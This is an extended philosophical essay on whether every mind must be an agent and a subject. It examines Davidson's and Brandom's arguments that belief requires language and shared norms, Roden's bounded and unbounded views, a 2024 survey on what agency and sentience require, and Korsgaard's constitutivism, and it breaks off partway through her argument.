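# Whether every mind must have agency and subjectivity

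## What do "mind", "agency" and "subjectivity" mean in this debate?

Philosophers disagree about whether everything with a mind must also be an agent (a being that can act) and a subject (a being with a point of view). Some think agency and subjectivity are part of what a mind is, so a mind without them is impossible. Others think people have generalised from their own minds, the only ones they know well, and that other minds could lack both. The first position comes largely from the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant and from later writers who explain thought through the capacity to give and weigh reasons.

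An imaginary creature lives under the ice of a distant moon. It melts channels towards warm vents and stores minerals for lean seasons. When a channel collapses, it tries other routes and remembers the one that worked. Visiting biologists find nothing in its behaviour or anatomy that amounts to an idea of itself. It has no morality either. It lives alone and never blames, promises or makes excuses. Does it have a mind?

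David Roden's *On Reason and Spectral Machines* compares some of the accounts of agency that bear on this case. Daryl Wennemann, who follows Kant, takes agency to be the capacity to justify one's actions by reasons and shared norms, which rules out the ice creature. Robert Brandom, an American pragmatist, separates "sentient" creatures, which respond to their surroundings in discriminating ways, from "sapient" ones, which can assess reasons and answer to them. He would call the creature sentient, and would add that any beliefs we ascribe to it exist only in our way of describing it. Daniel Dennett holds that if we must treat the creature as wanting warmth and believing that the vent lies to the north in order to predict its next channel, then it does want and believe these things, and there is no further fact to look for. Roden's *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018) gives the least demanding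 account, in which an agent need only be a system that keeps itself going by exploiting the world around it. Roden allows that such a system could be as capable as a human being and still answer to no communal norm.

These philosophers could all accept what the biologists saw and still disagree, partly because they use words differently. "Mind" is the least precise of these words. *The Five Marks of the Mental* (Pernu, 2017) lists five features that we associate with mental things: intentionality (being about something), consciousness, free will, teleology (being directed at goals) and normativity (being subject to standards of right and wrong). Pernu treats these as symptoms rather than a definition, and compares mind to life. Growth, metabolism and reproduction usually occur together, but no set of features belongs to all living things and to nothing else. The ice creature has goals and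 probably intentionality, but it lacks normativity, and we don't know whether it is conscious. An older tradition, which goes back to Franz Brentano in the nineteenth century, treats intentionality alone as the test, so the creature has a mind if any of its states is about the vent. Pernu's looser approach is the better place to start, because a definition of "mind" that included agency or selfhood would settle in advance whether every mind must have them.

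### Grades of agency

Most philosophers of action start from intentional action. The standard theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, is that a movement is an intentional action when the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. The condition "in the right way" rules out cases like one imagined by Donald Davidson, the American philosopher behind much of this theory. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire causes the man's fall, but he does not drop the man intentionally.

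The standard theory suits people but fits bacteria badly, which is one reason to recognise more than one grade of agency. *Minimal agency* is a system's capacity to regulate its own exchanges with its surroundings in ways that can succeed or fail for that system. A bacterium that swims towards food has this capacity. In a 2009 account of this kind, Barandiaran and colleagues describe an agent as a unified thing, distinct from its environment, that does something by itself in accord with a goal. The bacterium's goal is to go on existing, and it does not need to represent that goal internally.

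*Intentional agency* is acting on states that represent how things are, such as beliefs, and states that set goals, such as desires. For example, a woman turns on the light because she wants to read and believes the switch is by the door. If the light alerts a burglar, she also alerts him, though not intentionally.

*Rational agency* is acting on reasons that the agent can assess, endorse or reject. A smoker exercises rational agency when they ask whether their craving for a cigarette is any reason to light one, and wish to be free of the craving. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that such reflection on one's own motives separates persons from other agents. Wennemann's version also requires a community whose norms the agent shares.

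A higher grade of agency does not necessarily include the lower ones. Barandiaran and colleagues require metabolic self-maintenance for minimal agency, so a robot that acted on real beliefs and desires would have intentional agency but, by their standard, no minimal agency. The grades can also be hard to tell apart. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Kim Sterelny has argued that an explanation in terms of desires can sometimes be replaced by an equally good one in terms of drives, which need no representation. It may therefore be difficult to establish whether the ice creature *wants* warmth or merely has a mechanism that moves it towards heat, even by studying it in a laboratory. Davidson held that beliefs and desires require language, so on his view the creature, which has no language, cannot want warmth.

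### Senses of subjectivity

"Subjectivity" means having a point of view, and that phrase covers several things.

The most basic sense of "subjectivity" is *phenomenal consciousness*, which means having experiences, such as the sting of a burnt finger. A creature has it if there is something it is like to be that creature. If the ice creature feels nothing when a channel freezes over, it lacks subjectivity in this sense, however cleverly it digs its way out.

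A *minimal self* is the bare sense in which an experience is there for someone, before any thought about oneself. Someone who wakes in a strange room with a toothache may not know for a moment where she is, but she does not have to work out whose toothache it is. Philosophers disagree about whether the minimal self is a separate part of experience or only another way of describing what it is to have an experience.

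A *self-concept* is the ability to think of oneself as oneself. A patient in a waiting room who hears a surname and realises "that's me" is using one. P. F. Strawson, a British philosopher who revived Kant's arguments in the 1960s, described self-consciousness in a similar way, as the ability to ascribe different experiences to oneself while being aware that they all belong to one subject. A newborn presumably feels hunger long before it has this ability.

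The biologists who reported that the ice creature has "no sense of self" had evidence, at most, about its self-concept. Their finding doesn't settle the question for the other two senses.

### How strong is "must"?

Anyone who claims that a mind *must* be an agent or a subject owes an account of the "must".

The word "must" could express *conceptual necessity*, a condition that holds because of what the concept means. A debt needs a creditor, so a story about a debt with no creditor isn't about a debt. If agency is necessary for mind in this way, then filling in the details of a story about a mind without agency will show that the story isn't about a mind.

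The "must" could express natural law. Human sight needs light within a certain band of wavelengths, but there is no contradiction in a creature that sees by other means. Similarly, if neuroscientists found that no brain can produce experience without also modelling its body, that would be an important discovery about brains, but a philosopher could still coherently describe an exception.

The "must" could also express only a working assumption. A biologist who watches a crow drop stones into a tube of water has to assume that the crow is trying to get something, because otherwise she couldn't tell which of its movements to record. The study may need that assumption even if it is false. Needing to treat a creature as an agent in order to study it is a fact about our methods, and it doesn't show that the creature could not have a mind without being an agent.

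Even if every known mind has a feature, that does not make the feature conceptually necessary for having a mind. Every creature that everyone agrees has a mind was once smaller than it is now, because those creatures are animals and animals grow. Nobody infers that growing is part of having a mind, because we can easily describe a being that was assembled at full size and could think from its first minute. A self-concept, or the habit of answering for one's conduct, might be universal among minds that discuss philosophy in the same accidental way, since all the undisputed examples belong to one species of social primate. Lilian O'Brien observes in *Intentional agency* that the intentional agents we consider are usually also persons or moral agents, and that the features that make them so tend to catch our attention. These agents are therefore a poor sample for working out what is essential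 to agency.

The growth example is of limited help here, because both sides can easily describe the counterexample about growth but dispute whether the one about selfhood and reasons makes sense. It is unclear how far inspecting our concepts can help with that dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, Sims argued in 2019 that our concept of an agent descends from a simple mental mechanism for picking out agents, and that philosophers should therefore not try to analyse it by reflection alone. *Notes to Agency* replies that the standard theory can survive as an account of one central kind of agency, whatever the word "agent" means. That seems right, but it gives up the claim that the theory covers every agent.

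### Bounded and unbounded views

The labels for the two sides are Roden's, shortened here. The *bounded view* is that all possible agents must meet the conditions that human agents meet. The *unbounded view* is that no one can know such conditions before meeting or making the agents concerned.

As Roden describes it, the bounded view holds that there are conditions every agent satisfies, and that any agent that knows it is an agent can correctly infer what they are. The second claim would entitle a philosopher on Earth to draw conclusions about life under the ice of another world. Someone who denies the bounded view can still accept that future agents could turn out to be as talkative and sociable as we are. Roden (2015), in *Brandom and Posthuman Agency*, leaves the nature of those agents for experience or engineering to settle.

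Defenders of the bounded view usually need a *transcendental argument* to reach conclusions about every possible agent. Such an argument claims that something must be true because thought, experience or action would otherwise be impossible. In the pattern described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments*, X is necessary for Y to be possible, and Y is the case, so X is the case too. Kant's best-known example starts from the fact that I am aware of my experiences as coming one after another. To be aware of that order, I must be aware of something that lasts from the earlier experience to the later. My impressions do not last, and I find no permanent self when I look inward, so the lasting thing must be an object outside me. A sceptic who grants that experiences have an order in time has therefore already conceded an external world.

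Arguments of this sort usually start from how *I* or *we* think and experience, because a sceptic can hardly deny that we do. For the present debate, that starting point is a weakness. Strawson argued that a self-conscious being must have experience of objects that exist independently of it. Even if he was right, nothing follows about a creature that has experiences but no self-concept. Davidson started from thought itself and concluded that a creature can have thoughts only if other thinking creatures share its world. If his account of what gives a thought its content holds for everything that thinks, then the ice creature has no thoughts.

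In *Transcendental Arguments*, Stern defends a modest form of these arguments, which aims to show only how things must appear to us or how we must believe them to be. A modest argument about agency would leave us with a working assumption, and the bounded view needs much more than that.

### Folk psychology and eliminativism

Both sides mostly describe minds using *folk psychology*, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. In Pernu's example, he took an umbrella with him in the morning because he believed that it was going to rain. Philosophers call such a belief a *propositional attitude*, a mental state directed at a statement, in this case "it is going to rain".

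*Eliminativism* is the view that some supposed feature of minds, such as belief or the self, does not exist. An eliminativist about belief sees the umbrella story roughly as a modern doctor sees the old explanation of fevers by an imbalance of humours, or bodily fluids. That explanation may have led to some useful predictions, but it referred to nothing real. Eliminativism is stronger than *reductionism about the self*, on which selves exist but consist only in simpler physical and mental events, as an army consists of soldiers. Few philosophers are comfortable with eliminativism about belief. Jerry Fodor, whom Pernu quotes, wrote that "it's the end of the world" if his wanting is not literally responsible for his reaching.

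Eliminativism complicates the debate because it applies to humans too. If there are no beliefs, then humans lack intentional agency as defined above, and a bounded view that requires belief for agency excludes the case it was modelled on.

### What people think agency requires

If the meaning of the word "agency" determined what agency requires, competent speakers might be expected to agree about the requirements. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that tests this, although its main subject was machines. The respondents were 582 AI researchers who had published at leading venues and 825 US adults. Near the start, each person was randomly assigned one word ("agency", "sentience" or "consciousness") and asked which of eight capacities it requires. The table gives the percentage who chose each capacity for "agency" and "sentience",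 with the number of people who answered.

| Capacity | Agency: researchers (191) | Agency: public (270) | Sentience: researchers (194) | Sentience: public (271) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and awareness | 76 | 74 | 73 | 77 |
| Motivation and action | 71 | 69 | 54 | 54 |
| Intelligence | 66 | 66 | 46 | 53 |
| Self-awareness | 54 | 71 | 69 | 83 |
| Free will | 50 | 72 | 46 | 65 |
| Subjective experience | 27 | 45 | 55 | 49 |
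| Valenced experience (pleasure, pain) | 25 | 43 | 40 | 59 |
| Emotions | 23 | 43 | 47 | 68 |

The survey defined "motivation and action" as having and acting on desires, preferences and other motivational states, which is close to intentional agency. About three in ten people in each group did not think that agency requires it. "Self-awareness" meant awareness of oneself as an individual, roughly a self-concept, and "subjective experience" meant experiences that feel like something from a single point of view, which is phenomenal consciousness. Most people in each group thought that agency requires self-awareness, but only a minority thought that it requires subjective experience, so the majority answer to whether an agent must be a "subject" depends on which sense is meant. At least a quarter of each group must have chosen self-awareness but not subjective experience, though some of these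 people may have chosen emotions or valenced experience instead. The survey's list had no item corresponding to a minimal self.

The figures for sentience are a reason not to rely too heavily on these survey results. Philosophers commonly treat experience as central to sentience, yet only about half of each group thought that sentience requires it. Dreksler and colleagues suggest that people may use the words differently from philosophers, that the short definitions may have failed to convey the idea, or that respondents may not have thought about them for long. Philosophers also disagree about the word, and for Brandom a parrot need only react differently to different things to count as "sentient". Another weakness is that only 6.2% of the researchers who received the invitation took part.

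Still, 46% of the researchers who answered about agency did not think it requires self-awareness. It is more likely that the word has no settled meaning on this point than that nearly half of them missed a connection as plain as the one between a debt and a creditor. But a conceptual truth need not be obvious, and Davidson and Brandom both think that long argument can uncover conditions on thought and agency that no questionnaire would reveal.

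## Must every agent share a language and answer to reasons?

Davidson and Brandom both argue that agents must share a language and answer to reasons, at least if they have beliefs and intentions of their own. If they are right, we can know without visiting the ice creature that it has no beliefs, because it has no language and lives alone. The bounded view depends heavily on these arguments, since it has few other ways to reach conclusions about agents that no one has met.

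### What the bounded view needs

Roden sets out the bounded view as a numbered argument about "posthumans". By this he means descendants of present-day humans, born or built, that technology has changed so much that they are no longer human. Here is a slightly simplified version of the argument.

1. Every agent is subject to certain constraints.
2. If an agent knows itself to be one, it can correctly infer that every agent is subject to them.
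3. Humans know that they are agents.
4. So humans can correctly infer that every agent is subject to these constraints.
5. Posthumans, if there were any, would be agents.
6. So humans can correctly infer that posthumans would be subject to them too.

Step 4 follows from premises 2 and 3. Premise 5 is true by stipulation, since Roden reserves "posthuman" for agents. Only someone who doubts that agents exist, or that we know we are agents, would reject premise 3.

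Premise 1 is easy to accept if the constraints are modest. Every agent presumably does something and can fail at it. There might also be constraints that no agent could discover by reflection. Every organism on Earth contained nucleic acids for billions of years before anyone knew it, and no one could have worked this out by thinking about what it is to be alive.

The argument therefore depends on premise 2, the claim that knowing oneself to be an agent is enough to find out what all agents must be like. Premise 2 also makes premise 1 redundant, since nobody can *correctly* infer that a constraint applies to all agents unless it does. To support premise 2, a philosopher has to name some constraints and show how reflection reveals them. Davidson proposes that agents must have language, and Brandom adds that they must belong to a community whose members hold one another to account.

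### Davidson's route from belief to language

Davidson's *Thought and Talk* (1975) begins with the easier claim that speaking depends on thinking. Someone who says "The candle is out" in English must intend to say something that is true only if a certain candle is out, and must believe that these sounds will express it. Davidson's controversial claim is that thinking also depends on speaking.

As Roden reconstructs the argument, to believe that there is a cat behind the wall is to hold it true that there is one. Davidson thinks that holding something true requires a grasp of truth and of the possibility of being mistaken, so a creature that has beliefs must also have the concept of belief. Nobody can have that concept without using it, which means being able to attribute true and false beliefs about the same cat to others. Attributing a belief to another creature requires sharing a language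 with it, so a creature without language cannot believe anything.

Davidson also held that desires, intentions and the other propositional attitudes depend on beliefs. On his view, a creature without language would therefore lack intentional agency. It might still feel pain, so even if the argument were sound, it would not show that every mind needs a language.

The same essay contains Davidson's best-known example. We say that a dog knows its master is home. The master is Mr Smith, the president of the bank. Does the dog know that Mr Smith is home, or that the president of the bank is? Davidson replies that we have no real idea how to settle these questions. We usually know how to settle them for a person. Mr Smith's daughter might know that her father is home without knowing that the bank has just promoted him, and a short conversation would show this.

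The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* reports the philosopher David Armstrong's reply that when we say what a dog believes, we are usually just picking out the situation the belief is about and leaving open how the dog thinks of that situation. Other philosophers reply that experiments could narrow down how the dog thinks of it. If the dog greets a stranger wearing its master's coat, for example, it probably recognises its master largely by smell.

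Davidson had a further argument, which would undermine Armstrong's reply. He held that a belief can be about a cat only if the believer has many other true beliefs about cats, such as that they are alive and that they persist through changes. Without these, we could not say that the belief was about a cat rather than something else, such as the surface of a cat. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this seems to prevent any two people from having beliefs about the same thing, because no two people share all their background beliefs. Davidson never gave a fixed list of the beliefs needed, and he could relax the requirement, but an experienced dog may well then meet it. It behaves as if it expects cats to run, climb and scratch, and to still be behind the sofa after they disappear there.

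In *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, Hans-Johann Glock takes a middle position. He holds that animals can have simple thoughts, but that our reports of those thoughts never quite fit, because our words have conceptual connections that go beyond anything the animal does. This seems right about Mr Smith's dog. "The dog knows that the president of the bank is home" sounds absurd because of what we know about banks, but that is no evidence that the dog knows nothing.

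### Does a believer need the concept of belief?

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson used examples like the dog to make us less confident in attributing particular beliefs to animals, but he did not claim that they prove animals have no beliefs. His argument for that conclusion was that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, which in turn requires language. Adina Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), argues that this argument fails whichever way we understand "the concept of belief".

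Psychologists often test for a demanding version of the concept of belief. In a well-known experiment, a child sees a boy called Maxi put chocolate in a cupboard and leave the room. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to another cupboard. The experimenter asks where Maxi will look. Most children under about four point to where the chocolate is now, which suggests they don't yet understand false beliefs. Yet children of two and three already talk about what they want and think. Roskies gives the example of a child who says, "I want the green monkey!" If these children have beliefs but lack the concept of belief, then having beliefs does not require the concept.

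Some psychologists think the standard test is too hard because it depends on language and self-control. They have argued, using tests that measure where infants look, that children understand false beliefs before they can talk. If so, the concept of belief does not require language. Roskies concedes that the infants may have had something less than the full concept. Davidson could then still claim that the concept requires language, but he would have to account for two-year-olds, who talk but fail the standard test.

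Davidson probably had a less demanding concept in mind, which is the understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. He thought surprise was a sign of this understanding. Suppose a man believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none. To be surprised about the coin, he must notice that what he believed was false, whereas a loud noise could startle him without his having any view about his own beliefs.

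Roskies replies that infants can be surprised too. She cites research by the psychologist Karen Wynn, among others. In a 1992 experiment, Wynn showed five-month-olds a doll on a small stage, raised a screen to hide it, and let them see a hand place a second doll behind the screen. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was one doll than if there were two.

This shows that the infants expected two dolls and noticed that something was wrong. It does not show that they thought of their expectation as false, so a defender of Davidson can say that they were only startled. But this defence makes it harder to see why a believer needs the concept of belief. The infant was in a state that represented two dolls, the state was wrong, and what she saw affected her. It is unclear what the further thought "I was mistaken" would add to her having expected two dolls. A map can be wrong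 without representing that maps can be wrong. Beliefs may differ from maps in this respect, but Davidson needs an argument for that. Saying that believers "hold true" what they believe is not enough, because an infant might hold something true just by being ready to act on it.

Davidson's step from the concept of belief to language is also weak, as he came close to admitting. He said he did not know how to show that communication is the only way to get the idea of objective truth, and offered an analogy. Someone bolted to the ground could see an object's direction but would need a second vantage point to work out its distance. Similarly, Davidson suggested, two creatures that respond to the same object and talk to each other can get the idea of how the object really is, as opposed to how it seems to one of them. Roskies objects that this "triangulation" does not obviously require speech.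 Two wolves that hunt an elk together also respond to the same animal and to each other. She adds that I must already regard the other creature as part of an external world before it can give me a second vantage point, so triangulation cannot be the source of the idea of such a world.

A simpler objection to Davidson is that we can successfully explain what animals do by attributing beliefs to them. Davidson had a good answer. Someone who knew nothing about engineering might explain the path of a heat-seeking missile by saying that it wanted to hit an aeroplane, and might have no better explanation, but he would still be wrong. So the usefulness of attributing beliefs to dogs does not prove that they have beliefs, though it is some evidence, and much better evidence than in the case of the missile. Roskies points out that Davidson would have attributed beliefs to a silent person based on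 what the person did. He needed a special reason to refuse to do the same for an animal, and his argument about the concept of belief does not provide one.

### Brandom's scorekeepers

Brandom agrees with Davidson that beliefs require language, but he argues more from what people do together than from what a believer must understand. He begins by objecting to Dennett, who holds that anything we can predict well enough by attributing beliefs to it really has them. Attributing a belief is itself a mental act about something. If all such acts got their meaning from an interpreter, the interpreter's own acts would need another interpreter, and so on without end. Brandom concludes that some creatures must have *original* intentionality, which does not depend on interpretation by anyone outside their community. Frogs that catch flies and robots that run through mazes have only *derived* intentionality,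 which depends on how we describe them.

Brandom holds that original intentionality belongs to members of a community who treat one another as responsible for what they say. A woman who says "This scarf is red" commits herself to the claim that the scarf is coloured, and other people may ask how she knows. If she has seen the scarf in daylight, she is entitled to her claim. A parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees something red may be just as good at telling colours apart, but it is merely sentient, not sapient as she is, because it has not committed itself to anything.

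Roden uses Spider-Man to explain how this works between speakers who know different things. Someone sees a costumed figure climbing a skyscraper and says that Spider-Man is climbing the building. She does not know that Spider-Man is Peter Parker, so she is not entitled to conclude that Peter Parker is climbing it, but a friend who knows the secret is. To understand her, the friend has to keep track of what she is committed and entitled to say, and how this differs from what he would say himself. Brandom calls this "deontic scorekeeping" ("deontic" means concerned with what is required or permitted). He thinks that what a claim is about depends on the score that speakers keep, and that no official scorer settles it for everyone.

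In the terms used so far, Brandom makes genuine intentional agency depend on rational agency. On his view, the ice creature has neither, because it holds nobody to account and nobody holds it to account.

### Reason without human beings

Several philosophers who draw on Brandom's tradition deny that his theory flatters the human species. The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani and the British philosopher Ray Brassier defend a position called "inhumanism". According to Roden, they think that what matters about humanity is its power to revise its idea of itself by giving and asking for reasons. That power does not require a particular kind of body. Peter Wolfendale, who defends a rationalist inhumanism in *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens* (2018), also separates rational agency from the human animal.

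Chess is the same game whether people play it with wooden pieces, on screens or by post, but it depends on its rules, because a piece that you may move however you like is not a bishop. Similarly, an inhumanist can allow a mind to have any body and still insist that it must be able to follow and question reasons. This standard does not favor members of the human species, since a newborn baby does not yet meet it and a machine that could take part in an argument would. But it does favor an activity that philosophers know from human life.

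Inhumanists also use the word "subject" in an unusual way. In a passage that Roden quotes in *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, Brassier connects subjectivity with acknowledging a rule, which makes it possible to break the rule. He adds that a mechanism can bring about this acknowledgement without "the awareness of a conscious self". Subjectivity of this kind need not include phenomenal consciousness, so even if every mind were a subject in Brassier's sense, it would not follow that every mind has experiences.

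Removing biology from the account of reason answers the charge of favouritism towards humans, but it does not support premise 2 of Roden's argument. The fact that chess players must follow the rules of chess does not show that everyone who plays a game is playing chess. An inhumanist could say that a creature that never deals in reasons has no real mind, but then the disagreement would be partly about what counts as a mind. To make it more than a dispute over the word "mind", inhumanists need to show that meaning itself depends on the kind of norms that speakers share. Brandom offers the most detailed attempt to show this.

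### What makes a rule the rule?

Brandom wants to explain meaning by norms, so he cannot assume that creatures already mean things when he explains where norms come from. He also accepts that animals without language came first and that animals with language arose naturally. He therefore needs to explain how creatures that do not yet have thoughts could establish norms through their behaviour. Roden calls this the norm-grounding problem and argues that Brandom has not solved it.

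The first norms cannot have been rules that anyone stated, because following a stated rule requires knowing how to interpret it. If this knowledge also consisted of stated rules, then those rules would need interpreting too. Brandom says instead that norms are implicit in what people do. One might think, then, that a norm is just a regularity in behaviour. Saul Kripke, an American philosopher, explained in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein why this won't work. Suppose that a pupil has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. All her answers fit the rule for addition, but they also fit the rule for a function that Kripke called "quus":

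x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

If a teacher asks a pupil for the sum of 60 and 7, the pupil should say 67 if she has been adding, and 5 if she has been "quadding", which means following the function quus. Her past answers do not settle which rule she was following, because quus matches addition below a certain limit. Giving her sums with larger numbers doesn't help, because there will always be another function like quus with a limit above the largest number she has reached.

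The pupil's disposition to say 67 if the teacher asked doesn't establish that she was adding, because she is also disposed to make mistakes. When she is tired, she forgets to carry and says that 48 plus 35 is 73. If her rule were whatever her dispositions lead her to do, 73 would be the right answer by her rule, and she could never make a mistake. This is why Brandom rejects the view that dispositions determine which rule someone is following.

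Roden mentions an alternative proposal by John Heil and C. B. Martin, who think of a disposition as a real power that something else can block. On their view, the pupil may have had the disposition to add all along, but tiredness blocked it. This would create a different problem for Brandom. If the pupil's own powers can make the difference between following a rule and breaking it, then a creature that lives alone could also follow rules, and there is less reason to think that norms need a community.

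Brandom himself proposes that norms exist when creatures treat one another's actions as correct or incorrect, for instance by punishing some actions. In one of his examples, a ticket-taker who accepts a ticket and lets its holder in treats the holder as entitled to enter, and by doing so *makes* the holder entitled. Brandom thinks this sort of behaviour can be built up from reliable responses to stimuli, so it could have existed before language.

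Roden, who draws on criticisms by Dennett and Anandi Hattiangadi, replies that the problem about quus arises again in the ticket-taker example. Suppose the ticket-taker opens the door for a woman with a ticket. This fits a rule that lets in anyone with a ticket. It also fits a rule that lets in everybody, and one that lets in only ticket-holders born within five miles of the door, if she was born there. It even fits a rule that lets in nobody, if the ticket-taker has made a mistake. We could rule out some of these possibilities by watching for longer, but there would always be others.

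In Hattiangadi's example, Emma and John have not yet acquired language. John points to something and makes the sounds "That's red", and Emma kicks him. She might be treating him as committed to saying "That's not blue", or as committed to saying "That's not grue". ("Grue" is an invented colour word for things that are green up to a certain date and blue after it.) If Emma judged that John had called a blue thing red, her judgement would settle which. But that judgement would already have a meaning, and meaning is what Brandom set out to explain. If she merely reacted, her reaction fits too many rules to settle which commitment she treated him as having.

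A philosopher who thinks that the ice creature has real beliefs has to answer the question about quus, just as Brandom does. They must explain what makes the creature's state a belief about vents, rather than a belief about things that are vents until the year 30,000 and boulders afterwards. Its digging fits both descriptions. Roden's minimal account of agency avoids the difficulty, since an agent in his sense need not have beliefs.

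### Who interprets the interpreters?

An obvious reply is that the ticket-taker's rule is the one a sensible interpreter would attribute after watching the door, and that rule wouldn't mention birthplaces. More precisely, a group has a norm if a rational interpreter who knew all the facts about the group's behaviour would attribute that norm to it. Davidson and Dennett say similar things about beliefs, and Roden argues that Brandom's theory leads to the same view.

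But an interpreter must have thoughts, and Brandom says that having thoughts depends on belonging to a community with norms. If a community has norms only because an interpreter would find them there, then the interpreter's community needs an interpreter too, and so on. This is the regress that Brandom noticed in Dennett's theory. Imagining an ideal interpreter does not help, because we would still have to say what makes the ideal interpreter's thoughts be about tickets.

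Joseph Heath has suggested that norms arise when two people act, each expecting a certain response from the other, and adjust until their behaviour settles into a stable pattern. But two pendulum clocks on the same beam can also fall into step, because each shakes the beam slightly, and clocks have no norms. The difference seems to be that people *expect* things of each other, and an expectation already has content.

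Roden finds these theories of interpretation unilluminating, though he does not conclude that they are false. We know that people interpret one another, but not what all possible interpreters would have in common, so we can't use the idea of an interpreter to work out what all possible minds are like.

Brandom could reply that a condition may be necessary even if nobody can explain how anything came to meet it. We know that a promise needs a recipient, although we don't know how our ancestors started making promises. Perhaps thought likewise needs shared norms, even though their origin is a mystery. I think that reply would be fair if Roden were trying to show that Brandom's theory is false, but it gives premise 2 much less support. Anyone who understands promises can see that they need a recipient, but plenty of people who understand what a belief is think that their dogs have beliefs. The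 main reason to side with Brandom against them was that his theory would explain where meaning comes from, and that explanation lacks its most important part, an account of how shared norms began.

### Norms that are settled enough

A blog essay, *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020), makes a more promising reply to Roden. Brandom could admit that behaviour never picks out exactly one norm, but say that it can still rule out enough of the alternatives. Actual regularities in behaviour rule out some norms, regularities that would persist in other circumstances rule out more, and regularities that people maintain by correcting one another rule out still more. Eventually, the essay suggests, saying that people mean one thing rather than another is no longer arbitrary. Dennett takes a similar view of beliefs.

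It is hard to say what "enough" means here, because however much we learn about the pupil's sums and her teacher's corrections, infinitely many rules like quus will fit them. Whether addition is simpler than these rules depends on the language we define them in. Quus is more complicated than addition only in a language that has a word for addition and no word for quus. In a language with a basic word for quus, addition would take longer to define. So if simplicity decides what people mean, somebody has to choose the language to measure it in, and that seems to require an interpreter.

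The blog essay also discusses *A Spirit of Trust*, Brandom's 2019 book on Hegel, which treats looseness in norms as an advantage. Brandom's example is a judge applying the law to a new case. A town might, for instance, ban vehicles from its park, after which one judge fines a motorist and another lets off a child on a scooter. A third judge, faced with an electric bicycle, might say that the rule was always about motors. She has some authority to decide what the rule means, but she must make sense of the earlier decisions, and later judges may disagree with her. Brandom calls this way of reconstructing the past "recollective rationality". The norm was already partly settled, and her judgment settles it a little further.

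This is a convincing account of how law develops, and it answers anyone who thinks that a norm must be completely definite to be a norm. But judges can already read, remember and argue, so the account explains only how people who have concepts make them more precise, not how Emma and John could have acquired their first concept.

Saying that norms need only be settled enough also creates a problem for Brandom. If human thoughts can have meaning without that meaning being perfectly definite, then perhaps a frog's can too. A frog will snap at a small pellet as well as at a fly, so it is unclear whether the frog sees a fly as a fly or just as a small dark moving thing, but it clearly doesn't see the fly as a pond. Brandom can reply that a frog that snaps at a pellet merely fails to get a meal, whereas a speaker who says something false is open to correction by others. That difference is important,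 but it might only separate two kinds of thought, and Brandom needs it to separate having thoughts from not having them.

Davidson and Brandom may still be right about some agents. No dog believes that the president of the bank is home, because no dog has the idea of a bank, and it is hard to see how anyone could acquire that idea without language. Rational agency may also require language, or something that serves the same purpose, since it is hard to examine a reason without putting it into some form. The ice creature tries another route when a channel collapses, but it does not ask whether it had a good reason to choose the first one. It may still want warmth, and neither philosopher has shown that it can't.

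The failure of these two philosophers' arguments does not establish the unbounded view, which makes the much stronger claim that *no one* can know in advance what all agents must be like. A better argument for the bounded view might begin with what it is to act, without appealing to language.

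## Does being an agent commit a being to moral norms?

Human agents disown some of their motives, resent being cheated, and expect others to ask why they acted as they did. Some philosophers think agency depends on moral features like these. If so, the ice creature, which never blames anyone or makes a promise, may lack agency because it has no morality, even if an agent does not need a language.

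### Features of moral life that agency might require

One candidate is reflective endorsement, the ability to ask whether a desire is a reason to act, as when a smoker asks whether a craving is any reason to light a cigarette. Christine Korsgaard, an American Kantian philosopher, thinks this ability makes human action different in kind from what other animals do.

Frankfurt argued that being a person requires wanting certain desires to be the ones that move you to act. He compared two drug addicts. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to stay clean. The other has the same craving but does not care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt called the second addict a "wanton" and denied that he is a person. But he still counted wantons as agents, and he thought that young children and all nonhuman animals with desires are wantons.

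P. F. Strawson pointed out that a stranger who treads on your hand may hurt you just as much by accident as out of contempt, but you will resent it only in the second case. We often suspend resentment towards small children and people with severe mental illness, and think instead about how to manage or help them. Strawson was describing what it takes to be a full party to adult relationships, in which people hold one another responsible. A toddler is not yet a full party to them, but she is still acting when she throws her cup across the room.

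Wennemann sets the strictest requirement in *Posthuman Personhood*, where he holds that only members of a moral community are true agents. Roden points out that posthuman agents would then have to be social, and arguably have to use language, however strange their bodies and habits.

Frankfurt and Strawson describe features that only some agents have, so their accounts don't support the claim that every agent has a moral life. Wennemann does make that claim, but his definition of "true agency" isn't enough to show that a creature outside any community does not act. Korsgaard offers an argument for the claim.

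### Korsgaard's argument from unity

Korsgaard (2009), in *Self-Constitution*, defends a form of *constitutivism*, the view that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of what acting is. She compares acting to building a house. A house has to provide shelter, so anyone trying to build one is trying to give it walls and a roof. A builder who asks why he should bother with a roof has not understood what he is doing. Korsgaard thinks the same is true of someone who asks why she should follow the basic principles of practical reason, because she is already trying to follow them whenever she acts.

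Her argument has six main steps, which Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, examines in detail.

1. People cannot avoid acting, because choosing to do nothing is also an action.
2. To act is to make yourself the cause of some end.
3. You are the cause only if the movement comes from you as a whole, and not just from a desire at work inside you.
4. So you must choose which desires to act on, by a principle that you would apply in all relevantly similar cases.
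5. That principle must cover all rational beings, and the reasons it gives you must be reasons that they can share.
6. So anyone who acts is committed to acting only on principles that all rational beings could follow together in a workable cooperative system.

Korsgaard calls the requirement in step 4 the "categorical imperative" and the one in step 6 the "moral law". The requirement in step 4 is much weaker, although many readers of Kant use the two names for the same thing.

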